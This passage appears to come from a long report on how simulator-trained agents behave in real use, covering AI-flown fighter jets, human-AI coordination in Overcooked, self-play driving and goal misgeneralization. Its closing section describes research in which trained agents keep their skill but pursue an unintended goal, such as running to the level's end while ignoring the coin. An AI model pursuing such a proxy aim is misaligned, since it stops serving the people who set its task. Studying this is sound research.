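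Agents and pilots can both know something and still fail to use it in time. Liu and colleagues' language-model agents often understood a request in Chinese but still filled in the tool's fields in the wrong language. The FAA's pilot who told himself to get the nose down had a similar problem. Researchers could run the Delft test on two versions of a pretrained agent. One would practise predictable failures and the other varied ones, and then both would face the combined failure without warning. If the agent's general knowledge works as a pilot's does, the version with varied practice should find a way to land that nobody had taught it.

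## What happened when simulator-trained agents flew real aircraft

Pilots move between simulators and real aeroplanes throughout their careers. Since December 2022, AI agents trained in simulators have also flown real fighter jets. These flights are about the closest thing in the public evidence to a direct test of whether behaviour carries over in a job that people also practise in simulators. The results are hard to interpret because an agent can fly a real jet while dodging a simulated missile. How much a flight shows about carry-over depends on whether the opponent was also real and how the agent got its information about the opponent.

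### Air Combat Evolution

The US defence research agency DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) in 2019. In August 2020 it held a contest between agents flying simulated F-16s, and the winner beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. In December 2022, ACE agents flew the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments at Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the flights. Agents from four developers flew from varying starting conditions, with a safety pilot on board to take over if necessary. The opponents and weapons were simulated.

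The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 flight tests between 1 and 16 December, some of them for a second programme whose agents fought a simulated opponent from beyond visual range. Engineers could change an agent and fly it again within hours. Ryan Hefron, the Air Force officer who managed ACE, said the team had no major problems but "did encounter some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he thought was to be expected. DARPA did not describe the differences or say how large they were.

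Two features of the aircraft may have kept the differences between simulation and flight small. The X-62A's software can make it handle like other aircraft, and in these tests it imitated an F-16. If that F-16 was close to the one in the developers' simulators, the imitation narrowed the reality gap before the agent took control. The agents also had help with stability. Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, explains that an F-16 would not fly steadily without its flight-control computer, which treats a pilot's stick movements as requests. ACE agents controlled the jet through stick, rudder and throttle, as a pilot does, so they did not have to learn to balance it.

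In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) reports that these were the first close-range fights in the air between an AI-flown F-16 and a human-flown one. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to disconnect the agent during the dogfights.

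But the agent did not have to find its opponent. Both jets carried pods that linked them by radio, and the crewed F-16 sent its position and motion to the X-62A, which an enemy would not do. Hefron told The War Zone and other outlets that the data was noisier than in a simulation. Search, an Air Force test pilot, adds that fewer than 100 numbers may be enough to describe the opponent's state, whereas real sensors can produce megabits of data per second, which other software has to reduce to something the agent can use.

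James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, said that even with such good data there were "many deviations, many differences from the simulation environments". The agent received its opponent's position by radio, so poor sensing of the opponent is unlikely to explain most of these differences. Valpiani did not say what caused them, but they could have come from the way the jet flew, delays in the link, or a human opponent who fought differently from the simulated ones.

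Kohler reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that the team sometimes had a new version ready within a day. The line count does not separate changes to the agents from changes to the code that enforced safety rules or connected the agents to the aircraft, and a network's weights are not lines of code. Still, it suggests that getting from the simulator to the dogfights took a great deal of engineering. The flights are good evidence that a team can get simulator-trained agents to work in the air through repeated correction, but much weaker evidence that an agent can work there without changes.

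DARPA kept the score secret. Valpiani would say only that the agents "performed well in general", and cited national security when reporters asked who had won. Hefron argued that the question missed the nuance of the tests. A win does depend on the pilot and the starting position as well as on the agent, but the result against a human pilot is still what readers would most want to know about an agent trained in a simulator. Hefron compared the programme's achievements to the early days of self-driving cars, when a car might do well on a closed test track and then fail in downtown San Francisco.

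### Have Remy

In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, the advanced-projects division of the aircraft maker Lockheed Martin, on a project called Have Remy. They wanted to know whether agents trained in simplified, randomized simulations could fly a real jet in a missile-evasion task. Most public information about the flights comes from participants' interviews with Aerospace America and from Lockheed Martin's own account, *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026).

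The project went through these stages:

1. Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and trained them on billions of simulated missions, with randomized scenarios.
2. The best agents moved from a low-fidelity simulator to a medium-fidelity one and then to a high-fidelity one. In the last, students sat in the cockpit and watched the manoeuvres that they expected to experience in flight.
3. The team chose at least five agents for about half a dozen flights in the autumn of 2025.
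4. In the air, the crew picked an agent and a scenario on a tablet and pressed "go". The agent flew until it dodged the missile, the missile hit it, or the jet exceeded a safety limit, and then the crew took over.

James Wang, a flight test engineer who flew in the front seat, said the hope behind the randomization was that, once the agent is deployed, "the real-world dynamics are some intersection of all the domain randomizations" it met in training. On this view, behaviour carries over within the range that training covered, and Have Remy tested this on a fighter.

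Participants reported that the agents' simulator training carried over to real aircraft. Lockheed Martin reports over 100 test points and "robust sim-to-real transfer". Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said that the crews mostly saw what they expected, such as a half-roll followed by a pull, or a weave. The students had already watched agents fly in the high-fidelity simulator, so their expectations came partly from the agents' simulated behaviour. Wu's remark is therefore some evidence that decision patterns carried over, though it is only an impression from the cockpit.

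The agents sometimes made manoeuvres that Wu did not recognise as traditional ways to evade a missile. To turn left, a pilot normally banks left and pulls back on the stick, so that the lift from the wings draws the aircraft round. Wang recalled a left turn in which the agent instead banked right and pushed the stick forward, which reversed the force on the wings so that it pointed down and to the left. The jet turned left, but it went into a dive with the crew floating out of their seats, and Wang called the flight "extremely nauseating".

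Wu compared the agents with fighter pilots rather than with their own flying in the simulator, so the difference Wu saw doesn't show that their behaviour failed to carry over. The manoeuvre makes sense for an agent that learned in simulated jets with nobody inside. Pilots avoid pushing hard because people tolerate the resulting forces badly. Unless the reward formula penalised those forces, the agent had no reason to prefer the pilots' way of turning left, and it may have banked right and pushed many thousands of times in training.

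A less comfortable explanation is that the two ways of turning left had almost the same expected reward in that situation. A small difference between the real jet and the simulated one, perhaps a slightly slower roll, could then have changed which one the agent chose. If so, the agent would have banked left and pulled from the same start in the simulator, and its decision pattern did not carry over to the real jet.

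To find out which explanation is right, engineers would have to start the simulated jet and missile where the real flight began, let the agent fly freely, and repeat this under slightly different conditions. If the agent usually banked right and pushed, the manoeuvre over California was a faithful copy of its behaviour in the simulator. Feeding the recorded inputs back to the agent would not settle the question, because its fixed weights would normally just reproduce the recorded outputs.

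Lockheed Martin's engineers could recreate in simulation the behaviour they saw in flight, and students helped assess software that monitors how well an agent reproduces its simulated performance in the real world. Neither the company nor Aerospace America reports what the simulation or the software showed about the left turn. Recreating a flight afterwards is weaker evidence than predicting it, because engineers can adjust a simulator until it matches the flight.

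A smaller project did publish a comparison of this kind. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) trained a policy to steer a drone with a 1.7-metre wingspan towards another drone. In simulation, the policy swung the rudder rapidly from side to side and reduced the throttle when it lost its target for long. The real drone did both, so the behaviour carried over successfully, including a use of the rudder that no one would teach a pilot.

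An agent that flies a real aircraft the same way it flew in the simulator can still cause problems for the people flying alongside it. A wingman who expects a jet to bank left and climb will be badly placed if it dives instead. Simulator sessions can prepare the wingman for such an unusual manoeuvre only if the agent performs it there often enough for people to notice.

The missiles in Have Remy were simulated throughout, so the flights tested the agents with a real jet's physics, delays and measurement errors, but not against a real threat. The physics included hard manoeuvres that the simulator might have got wrong. In combat, an agent would depend on sensors to detect the missile, and Search notes that radar warning receivers can report threats that are not there. A real missile might also be harder to fool than the simulated one the agents learned to beat, and flying a real jet against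 that same simulated missile would not reveal the difference.

The three participants who spoke to Aerospace America stressed that they were not trying to avoid every missile, since in some scenarios no manoeuvre could have worked. An evasion rate alone would therefore be of little use. It would be more useful to know how often an agent had the same outcome in flight as in simulation from the same starting conditions. The team could probably have calculated this from its more than 100 test points, but nobody has published it.

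### A live target and a live sensor

HAVE HEAT, flown in April 2026, covered some of what the earlier tests had left out. The X-62A carried the Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that crewed fighters already use, to track a real T-38 jet trainer. The agent used the pod's data to fly the X-62A into position to intercept the T-38. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports a total of 27 intercepts over eight flights.

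Unlike in the 2023 dogfights, the target did not have to send its position. A spokesman for the test wing told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*) that the AI now locked on to targets itself, which people had done in the earlier tests. The agent's information therefore had the gaps and errors of a real sensor. Infrared sensors can lose a target that stands out too little against the sky, according to Search, so an agent that expects a steady track may perform poorly when this happens.

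A Lockheed Martin vice president says in the company's release that its AI can "effectively and reliably" turn sensor data into action. The 27 intercepts are encouraging, but the company does not give the number of attempts, so readers cannot work out how reliable the AI was. The release also does not describe any attempt by the T-38 to escape. The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’* lists engaging an uncooperative enemy among the difficulties the US armed forces still have to overcome.

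Nearly all of the earlier flights used one unusual jet. In July 2026 DARPA and the Air Force announced that an agent was flying an F-16, one of a group of ordinary fighters converted under a programme called VENOM. The War Zone reports that six jets were converted. According to DARPA (2026), the conversion automates the flight controls and sensors without altering the jet's core software, and a switch lets the pilot change between human and AI control.

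The VENOM jets are ordinary F-16s, so they are more like the aircraft that agents would fly in service than the X-62A, which was designed to imitate other jets. They can also sense their surroundings in ways that the X-62A could not in 2023. The announcement reports that testing is under way but does not give any results for the agents.

### Saab's trials on the Gripen E

Saab's tests began with Centaur, the Helsing agent that got a new version every week. Saab (2025) reports three flights on the Gripen E, starting on 28 May 2025, less than six months after the project began. The agent manoeuvred the aircraft in combat beyond visual range and told the pilot when to fire. On the third flight, on 3 June, it faced a real Gripen D and used sensor data to track it. Nordic Defence Sector adds that the Gripen D was crewed and that a safety pilot flew with the agent.

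The third flight came closer than most to testing distribution shift. Saab varied the starting distances and speeds, and cut off the agent's data from the command system to see whether it could cope. An agent that relied heavily on that data should have done worse without it. Saab presents the flights as a success but does not report how the agent's performance changed without the data.

Saab has, however, published something close to a score. Under the question "Who won?" on a slide, Nilsson answers "50/50…in May" and wonders what the result would be after another 150 years of virtual training. An even record against a human pilot would be impressive for an agent with five months of preparation. The slide does not give the number of fights, and it is unclear which fights Nilsson means, because Saab dates the flight against the Gripen D to June. There is also no matching figure from the simulator,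 so even a precise win rate would not show how much the agent's performance dropped when it moved to the aircraft.

In November 2026 Saab revealed that it had been flying its own agents. AIN reports that they had flown on the Gripen E for around two years, on tasks such as assessing an area, denying it to an enemy and judging the damage from an attack. Halldale reports that an agent also controlled the aircraft in combat scenarios beyond visual range, and that Saab now regards this ability as validated under real flight conditions. Saab has not published results to support that claim or said whether the opponents were real.

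The Gripen E keeps its mission software separate from the functions that keep it flying, which is one reason Saab can install a new agent quickly. This design also makes it easier to try an agent in the air, since a poor tactical decision need not interfere with the basic flight controls, but it doesn't improve the agent's tactical decisions. Valpiani said in 2024 that the United States had no route to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

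Errors in a simulator's physics may also matter less in long-range fights. In a dogfight, an agent that rolls slightly too slowly can lose its position within seconds. At long range, it usually has time to correct such errors, and the difficult part is judging what the opponent knows and will do next. An agent's handling of the aircraft could therefore carry over very well even if the agent had learned the wrong lessons about its opponents.

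### What the builders have published

The table shows which parts of the main tests were real. In every test the aircraft was real and a person on board could take over. The table leaves out the VENOM jets and Saab's own agents because DARPA and Saab have given too little detail about them.

| Flights | Opponent or threat | Source of the agent's information about it | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
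| ACE, December 2022 | Simulated aircraft | Computer | "Some differences" from simulation |
| ACE, September 2023 | Crewed F-16 | Radio link from the F-16 | Score withheld |
| Centaur, June 2025 | Crewed Gripen D | Sensors, with command-system data cut off in part of the test | Possibly "50/50", number of fights not given |
| Have Remy, autumn 2025 | Simulated missile | Computer | Over 100 test points, no success rate |
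| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | T-38 trainer | Infrared sensor on the X-62A | 27 intercepts, attempts not given |

Most of this information comes from organisations that want the agents to succeed. Lockheed Martin makes both the agents and the infrared pod in HAVE HEAT, and Saab hopes to sell its agents along with its fighters. The engineers and pilots who judged Have Remy a success had spent months on it, though they were also the people best placed to know. The missing failure rates do not imply that the agents did badly, since an air force has good reason to hide how often its agents lose from enemies who could learn from the defeats. But without figures, words such as "robust" and "reliably" are weak evidence of how well the agents performed.

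Van Hamersveld and colleagues first flew the small drone against a stationary target that existed only as computed data, where it succeeded in 5 of 6 attempts. It succeeded in 4 of 8 attempts against a moving computed target, and in 3 of 6 against a real drone whose operator was trying to evade it. These counts are far too small to show that each stage was harder than the one before, and the descriptions of the failures are more informative.

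In two attempts against the moving computed target, the drone steered away. The researchers think its estimate of the target's distance was far outside the range it was trained on. In one attempt against the real target, the camera software picked out a bird or another aircraft, which the human operators also mistook for the target. Both kinds of failure began with wrong information about the target. If fighter agents fail in similar ways, tests with computed missiles or radioed positions leave out a large share of their possible failures.

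In early flights, the drone's systems also supplied data only 10 to 20 times a second, although the policy had trained with 40 to 50 updates a second. After flying through a stationary computed target, the drone turned sharply to chase it again. Episodes in the simulator ended at the moment of interception, so training had never covered what to do next. A fighter agent could have the same gap if every simulated fight ended with the kill.

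This account is unusually open, but the group trained more than 120 policies and reports only on the one that succeeded in real flight. Have Remy's team also chose a few agents from dozens, but did so before the flights, based on their performance in simulation. Choosing in advance is fairer because the flights could still have gone badly. Neither result shows how well an average simulator-trained agent would fly a real aircraft.

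DARPA has been franker than the companies about what is still unknown. In its announcement of the VENOM flights, Valpiani, by then one of its programme managers, said that "many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI" in the fog and friction of modern war. The flights so far provide little evidence on those questions, because their opponents were simulated, transmitted their own positions or took part in a planned test. DARPA will next use the converted F-16s in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, which plans to study several agents at once, with incomplete information and changing conditions. DARPA expects the work to lead to human pilots commanding teams of uncrewed aircraft.

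## Whether people in operation behave like people in the simulator

Pilots who command uncrewed aircraft are part of the agents' working conditions, as weather and radar noise are, but people also respond to what an agent does. A captain may steer differently today because of what an agent-controlled escort boat did yesterday. The boat can therefore meet different human behaviour in service than in the simulator, even if the simulator had accurate physics and real captains at the consoles. How much this matters depends on whether the people are the agent's opponents or its partners, and in theory partners are the harder case.

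### Opponents and partners

Suppose the ship and its escort boat reach a gap between two buoys that is too narrow for them to pass through together. If one goes first while the other waits, both get through and the escort boat earns a point. If both go or both wait, the escort boat earns nothing.

| | Ship goes first | Ship waits |
|---|---|---|
| Boat goes first | 0 | 1 |
| Boat waits | 1 | 0 |

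Two conventions work equally well here, "ship first" and "boat first". If the boat learns by self-play, with a copy of itself steering the ship, it will probably settle on one of them and earn the full point every time. A run that differs only in its random seed may settle on the other and score just as well. Suppose the boat has learned to wait. It then scores *p* on average with a captain who goes first with probability *p*, and zero with a captain who always waits.

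The boat could score 0.5 on average with any captain by choosing at random with equal chances. It cannot guarantee a higher average, and with ten equally good conventions it could guarantee only 0.1. Its perfect score with a copy of itself is therefore weak evidence of how it will do with a captain.

Now suppose that an enemy steers the other vessel and loses a point whenever the boat gains one, which makes this a zero-sum game. The enemy can beat a boat that always waits by waiting too, so the boat's safest policy is to choose at random. It then scores 0.5 on average against a copy of itself and 0.5 against anyone else. More generally, a two-player zero-sum game has a value *v*, the highest average score that a player can guarantee against every opponent. If a policy π comes within ε of this minimax solution, then

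J(π, *o*) ≥ *v* − ε

for every opponent *o*, including people the agent has never met. An opponent's mistakes cannot push the average score below this floor.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) suggested that a human opponent's mistakes help the agent, which is why agents trained by self-play could beat human experts at games such as Go and StarCraft without ever having met a human. In one of their examples, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the human errs. In the cooperative version, the agent expects 8 points and gets only 1 when the human errs.

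The guarantee covers only the score, and only in the game the agent trained for, with the same physics and sensors. It also requires the policy to be close to the minimax solution, which winning in training does not establish and which is very hard to check in anything as complicated as air combat. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent trained against a single fixed opponent on average beat that opponent 14.5 to 0.1 but lost 0.7 to 14.3 to an agent trained with self-play.

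### Sharing a kitchen

Much of the evidence on cooperation with people comes from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two chefs in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. They earn the same reward, and they have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way. In one kitchen they can move around clockwise or anticlockwise, which poses much the same problem as the one with the buoys.

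Carroll and colleagues began this line of work. They recorded people playing about 16 two-player games in each of five kitchens. They trained networks to imitate the players, using half of the recordings for a model that an agent could practise with and the other half for a model that stood in for an unfamiliar human in the tests. Other agents practised by self-play or in a population of agents that trained together.

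The agents trained only with other agents did extremely well when paired with agents like themselves, but with the human model they struggled to match even a network that simply imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did much better. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 real people, who each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. Its advantage was statistically significant overall but smaller than in simulation.

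The failures were like the one at the buoys. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot, and waited there for soup while the person filled the bottom one. In the circular kitchen, self-play agents usually acted as if traffic would go only one way round, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues replaced the human model with a varied population of software partners in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained 32 agents by self-play from different random seeds and saved copies of each one untrained, half-trained and fully trained. A new agent then learned to work with all of these copies, and it had to adapt to them because their weights were frozen.

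In tests with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games, teams with this agent delivered more soup than teams with a self-play agent or an agent trained on a human model. People also preferred this agent as a partner. Including less skilled training partners made a large difference. With a stand-in for a human player, the agent's team averaged 10.6 deliveries per game, but only 4.7 if the agent had trained with fully trained partners alone. Strouse and colleagues noticed that real people rarely moved, which an agent that practises only with experts would hardly ever see.

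### Varying the kitchen as well as the partner

Carroll and colleagues had trained a separate agent for each kitchen. They suggested that an agent trained on many kitchens might have to learn more general ways of coordinating, which could make self-play work better with people. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. Their agent practised only with itself, but the kitchen kept changing, which makes a habit such as always going clockwise less useful because the next kitchen may have no loop to go around.

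Eighty people then played with the new agent and other agents, 40 in each of two difficult kitchens that the new agent had never seen. It scored higher than an agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method but lower than one trained by E3T, a self-play method that makes the partner's actions partly random. Both of those agents had trained in the kitchen where they were tested. But people rated the new agent a better partner than the E3T agent, and it collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent may lose points by adapting to a person's poor strategy. In 100 new kitchens with unfamiliar software partners, the Strouse and E3T agents both scored zero.

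Varying the task does not remove all arbitrary conventions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues compared methods in a simple game where two agents have to meet at one of two goals. With a new layout and a new partner, an agent trained by Jha and colleagues' method scored about half as much as an agent trained with varied layouts and varied partners.

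The group then tested its method in Overcooked. It trained the new agent with six self-play agents saved at several stages of training, all trained in varied kitchens. The new agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which requires some idea of what the partner is about to do. Seventy-three people played with six types of agent in random order, in the same two kitchens that Jha and colleagues had used. The new agent had the highest average score, and people found it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. E3T, which had scored highest with people in 2025, was not among the six types tested, so the study does not show that the new method beats it.

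This agent's decisions depend on its partner. In one situation, it usually put its onion in the nearest pot if its software partner was well trained. If the partner was poorly trained, it preferred to complete the soup in another pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking. That is sensible teamwork, but someone who has watched the agent work with an expert may not know what it will do with a beginner.

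Tests with software partners still tend to overstate how well agents perform with people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that agents generally scored lower with its 40 human participants than with other agents, and attributes this to differences in how well people knew the game.

### Too few people in training

Trainers who put real people in the simulator avoid some of these problems, but they can rarely afford to hire many. The agent may then learn the quirks of a few individuals. The number of different people matters more than the number of hours. Suppose one captain in ten turns without whistling, and the trainers pick their captains at random. The chance that none of *n* captains has this habit is 0.9ⁿ, which is 59 per cent for five captains. The trainers would need 29 captains to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one with the habit,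 and 29 may not be enough if all the captains come from the same school.

Models of people have the same weakness if they all imitate the same few players. Strouse and colleagues mention a study by Knott and colleagues in which agents that trained with several human models coped better with unfamiliar partners than agents that trained with one.

An easier test for overfitting is to pair agents from separate training runs. If they work together as well as each does with a copy of itself, their success probably does not depend on a convention specific to one run. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses this test for driving agents. But as Jha and colleagues point out, every run might settle on the same convention. The agents would then score well together, but a person who preferred a different convention would still collide with all of them.

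### People who learn what the agent does

People can also change their behaviour in response to the agent. Let *h*₀ be the way people behaved in training and *h*(π) the way they behave once they know the policy π. Training maximizes J(π, *h*₀), but users get J(π, *h*(π)). Recordings made before anyone had worked with the agent capture only *h*₀. Retraining the agent on newer recordings produces a different policy, and people may adjust to that one too.

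This adjustment often helps. Carroll and colleagues saw people learn the self-play agent's fixed delivery route and keep out of its way. They think this partly explains why the agent trained with a human model had a smaller advantage with real people than with the stand-in human, which could not learn. At the buoys, if a captain needs three failures to learn that a boat always waits, the boat would fail in the first three of 100 encounters and succeed in the other 97.

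A more flexible boat could do worse. If the boat and the captain both change their choice after every failure, they fail every time, like two people who keep stepping the same way in a corridor. An agent that trained only with frozen partners has never met a partner who was also adapting to it. Strouse and colleagues' agent still worked well with people, so this was not a serious problem in one-minute games of Overcooked, but it might be for colleagues who work together for months.

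These adjustments do not always show up in scores. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people who played Overcooked with an agent tended to deliver the soup themselves and left more of the onions to the agent. The agent therefore faced a different mix of situations, but the team's score did not noticeably change.

Some changes would be less benign. If captains notice that a whistle makes the boat move aside, they may start whistling to clear a path when they don't intend to turn. Captains who trust the boat may also look at it less often, a habit the Marine experiment tried to measure by counting glances. In both cases, the boat's good behaviour in its first month would help create the conditions in which it later fails.

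People who can tell the agent what to do have less need to guess what it will do. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) trained an Overcooked agent with extra rewards for delivering soup, filling pots and putting soup in dishes. The weights on these rewards varied at random between episodes, and the agent received them as input. People could then encourage or discourage each behaviour, and they found the agent more effective and more enjoyable to work with when they had this control. Similar controls should help people in operation too, as long as the agent has trained with each setting they can choose.

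### Predicting people after the agent has changed

With a good enough model of people, trainers could estimate how users will respond to a new policy before deploying it. But the model learns from people's responses to the old policy. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such a model stays accurate. In their task, which was much simpler than steering a ship, people read a short text and a language model's hints about what to look for, then decided whether a human or an AI had written the text.

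The study went through these stages:

1. The group collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers and trained small networks to predict how people would answer, given a text and its hints.
2. A language model then learned by reinforcement learning to write hints that, according to the human model, would lead people to the right answer.
3. New participants judged new texts with these hints, or with hints from language models trained in other ways.
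4. The group compared the human model's predictions with what people did in 11,774 of these trials, which covered four retrained language models.

The predicted share of people who answered "human" differed from the actual share by an average of 4.5 percentage points. The average covers eight groups of trials, one for each combination of language model and true author. The new hints also raised people's estimated accuracy from 50.2 per cent without any hints to 63.8 per cent.

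Data from real people accounted for much of the difference. When the group repeated the training with a language model playing the participants in the first stage, the resulting hints brought people's accuracy to only 55.2 per cent. With the original hints, the simulated participants had been right 76.4 per cent of the time and real people 51.3 per cent. The simulated customers that Zhou and colleagues tested were similarly unrealistic, making the agents' task too easy.

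The human model was least accurate for hints optimized against it, which is where trainers would rely on it most. It predicted that people given these hints would be right 71.2 per cent of the time, but they were right only 63.7 per cent of the time. Its predictions for people given hints from the other three language models were either correct or too low. As with the robots' critics, optimization tends to select whatever the model overestimates. Trainers who used a model of captains in the same way should expect the boat to do worse at sea than the model predicts.

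So a model of people can remain useful after the agent's policy changes, at least for predicting the average response to a single yes-or-no question. But the task leaves out most of what makes teamwork difficult. A participant's answer did not affect the next text, and people judged an average of only about a dozen texts each, so they had little time to form habits around the hints.

Errors would also accumulate over a longer interaction. Suppose a model of captains were off by 4.5 percentage points at every two-way choice. By the same calculation as for the waves, the chance that a simulated encounter matches a real one would be at least 0.955¹⁵, or about 50 per cent, after 15 choices, but this lower bound would fall to about 1 per cent after 100.

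### Self-play drivers in recorded traffic

Driving is a more practical test than cooking. Drivers have their own destinations, but they depend on shared conventions about who goes first. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy called Gigaflow on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving without human data. One network drove all of the cars, trucks, bicycles and pedestrians, up to 150 in each simulated world. The reward weights varied between road users, so some drove cautiously and others tended to run red lights. No driver could see another's weights, and each had to cope with a range of styles.

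The group then tested the policy in scenes from real roads. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes on the nuPlan benchmark and 187 in 44,097 on the Waymax benchmark. The researchers reviewed every collision and judged that the policy could have avoided five of those in Waymax and none in nuPlan. Most of the others happened because a scene began with vehicles or pedestrians already overlapping, or because the benchmark's own traffic drove into the car.

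These results are impressive, but the other cars in both benchmarks ran on a simple formula that keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, so the policy did not really drive among people. The cars followed the paths of recorded human drivers in Waymax and the centre of the lane in nuPlan. Each scene lasted 8 to 14 seconds.

Pure self-play can also produce conventions that people do not share. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this one of the main obstacles to using such policies on real roads. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much human data it takes to reduce the problem. They gave their agents a simple reward for reaching a destination without a crash, and penalized them for behaving differently from a network that imitated human drivers. The table shows how the agents performed in 10,000 new scenes where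 every other road user exactly repeated a recorded human movement.

| Human driving data | All collisions (%) | At-fault collisions (%) | Left the road (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 minutes | 3.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 30 minutes | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 hours | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 30 hours | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Training with half an hour of human driving data cut the agents' at-fault collisions by two-thirds, but they left the road more often. If no run had both problems, the share of runs with either one fell only from 2.7 to 2.1 per cent. The human data still seems to have helped a lot for such a small amount, since an agent trained mainly by imitation on 52 days of driving had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6 per cent.

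Recorded drivers do not react to the agent, which makes recorded traffic too harsh a test in one respect and too lenient in another. It is too harsh because if the agent slows down where the original driver did not, the car behind cannot brake in response and may hit it. Cornelisse and colleagues count at-fault collisions separately for this reason. It is too lenient because recorded drivers cannot misread the agent, hesitate when it hesitates at a junction, or learn to push in front of it if it always gives way. A policy can therefore fit in well with recorded traffic and still disrupt real traffic.

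Traffic that reacts can reveal some of these problems. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used an approach like Gigaflow's to train policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy them. On one set of simulated routes, their two policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100, compared with Gigaflow's 93. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had much less training, so the low scores do not show that the approach is unsound.

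The Tartu policies got stuck in 17 per cent of scenarios. Sometimes the car pulled out to pass another vehicle while a third was approaching. It and the oncoming car braked in time, and then neither moved. The oncoming car followed the benchmark's fixed rules, which did not include reversing to let another car through. A human driver would probably have reversed, waved or sounded the horn, but the policy had never trained with anyone who did.

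## Whether the agent's aim carries over along with its skill

The Tartu policies that braked and then sat facing an oncoming car visibly lacked the skill to handle the situation. The escort boat that obeys a ferry's whistle and leaves its ship still steers as well as ever, so its failure is a case of goal misgeneralization. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, say that this occurs when an agent in new conditions still has the abilities needed for the intended task, but its behaviour fits some other goal. Roughly, they count an agent as having those abilities if a little further training would get it to do the task. Their definition does not require a goal stored in the network, or any desire to reach it, so it can apply to very simple agents.

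### A coin that was always in the same place

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best-known uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The coin was always at the far right, so an agent could pass that test on thousands of new levels without anyone learning whether it was trying to reach the coin or the end of the level.

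Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, then moved it to random spots. The agents still ran and jumped skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

Counting coins can hide what an agent is aiming for, because the way to the end of a level often leads through the coin. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A baseline agent, included to check how many coins an agent picks up in passing, got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference could have come from the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

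When Langosco and colleagues also made the end wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times and kept moving right through it every time. Yet the critic, the network that estimated future reward during training, gave its highest values to places just before the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on those values. Although both networks were trained on the same rewards, the critic had learned to value the wall instead of the coin, while the network that chose the agent's actions had learned to move right.

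Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the effect, and more randomization reduced it further. But a little randomization is not always enough. In a maze game, the reward was a piece of cheese that at first always lay in the top right corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear in a larger and larger area around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

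Just changing how often objects appear can reveal that an agent has learned the wrong aim. In a third game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was good play. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

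### A partner who leads the agent wrong

Shah and colleagues' main example is closer to training alongside people. In a simulated 3D world, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. It earned reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert software partner often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The partner sometimes disappeared partway through, and the agent continued in the order it had seen.

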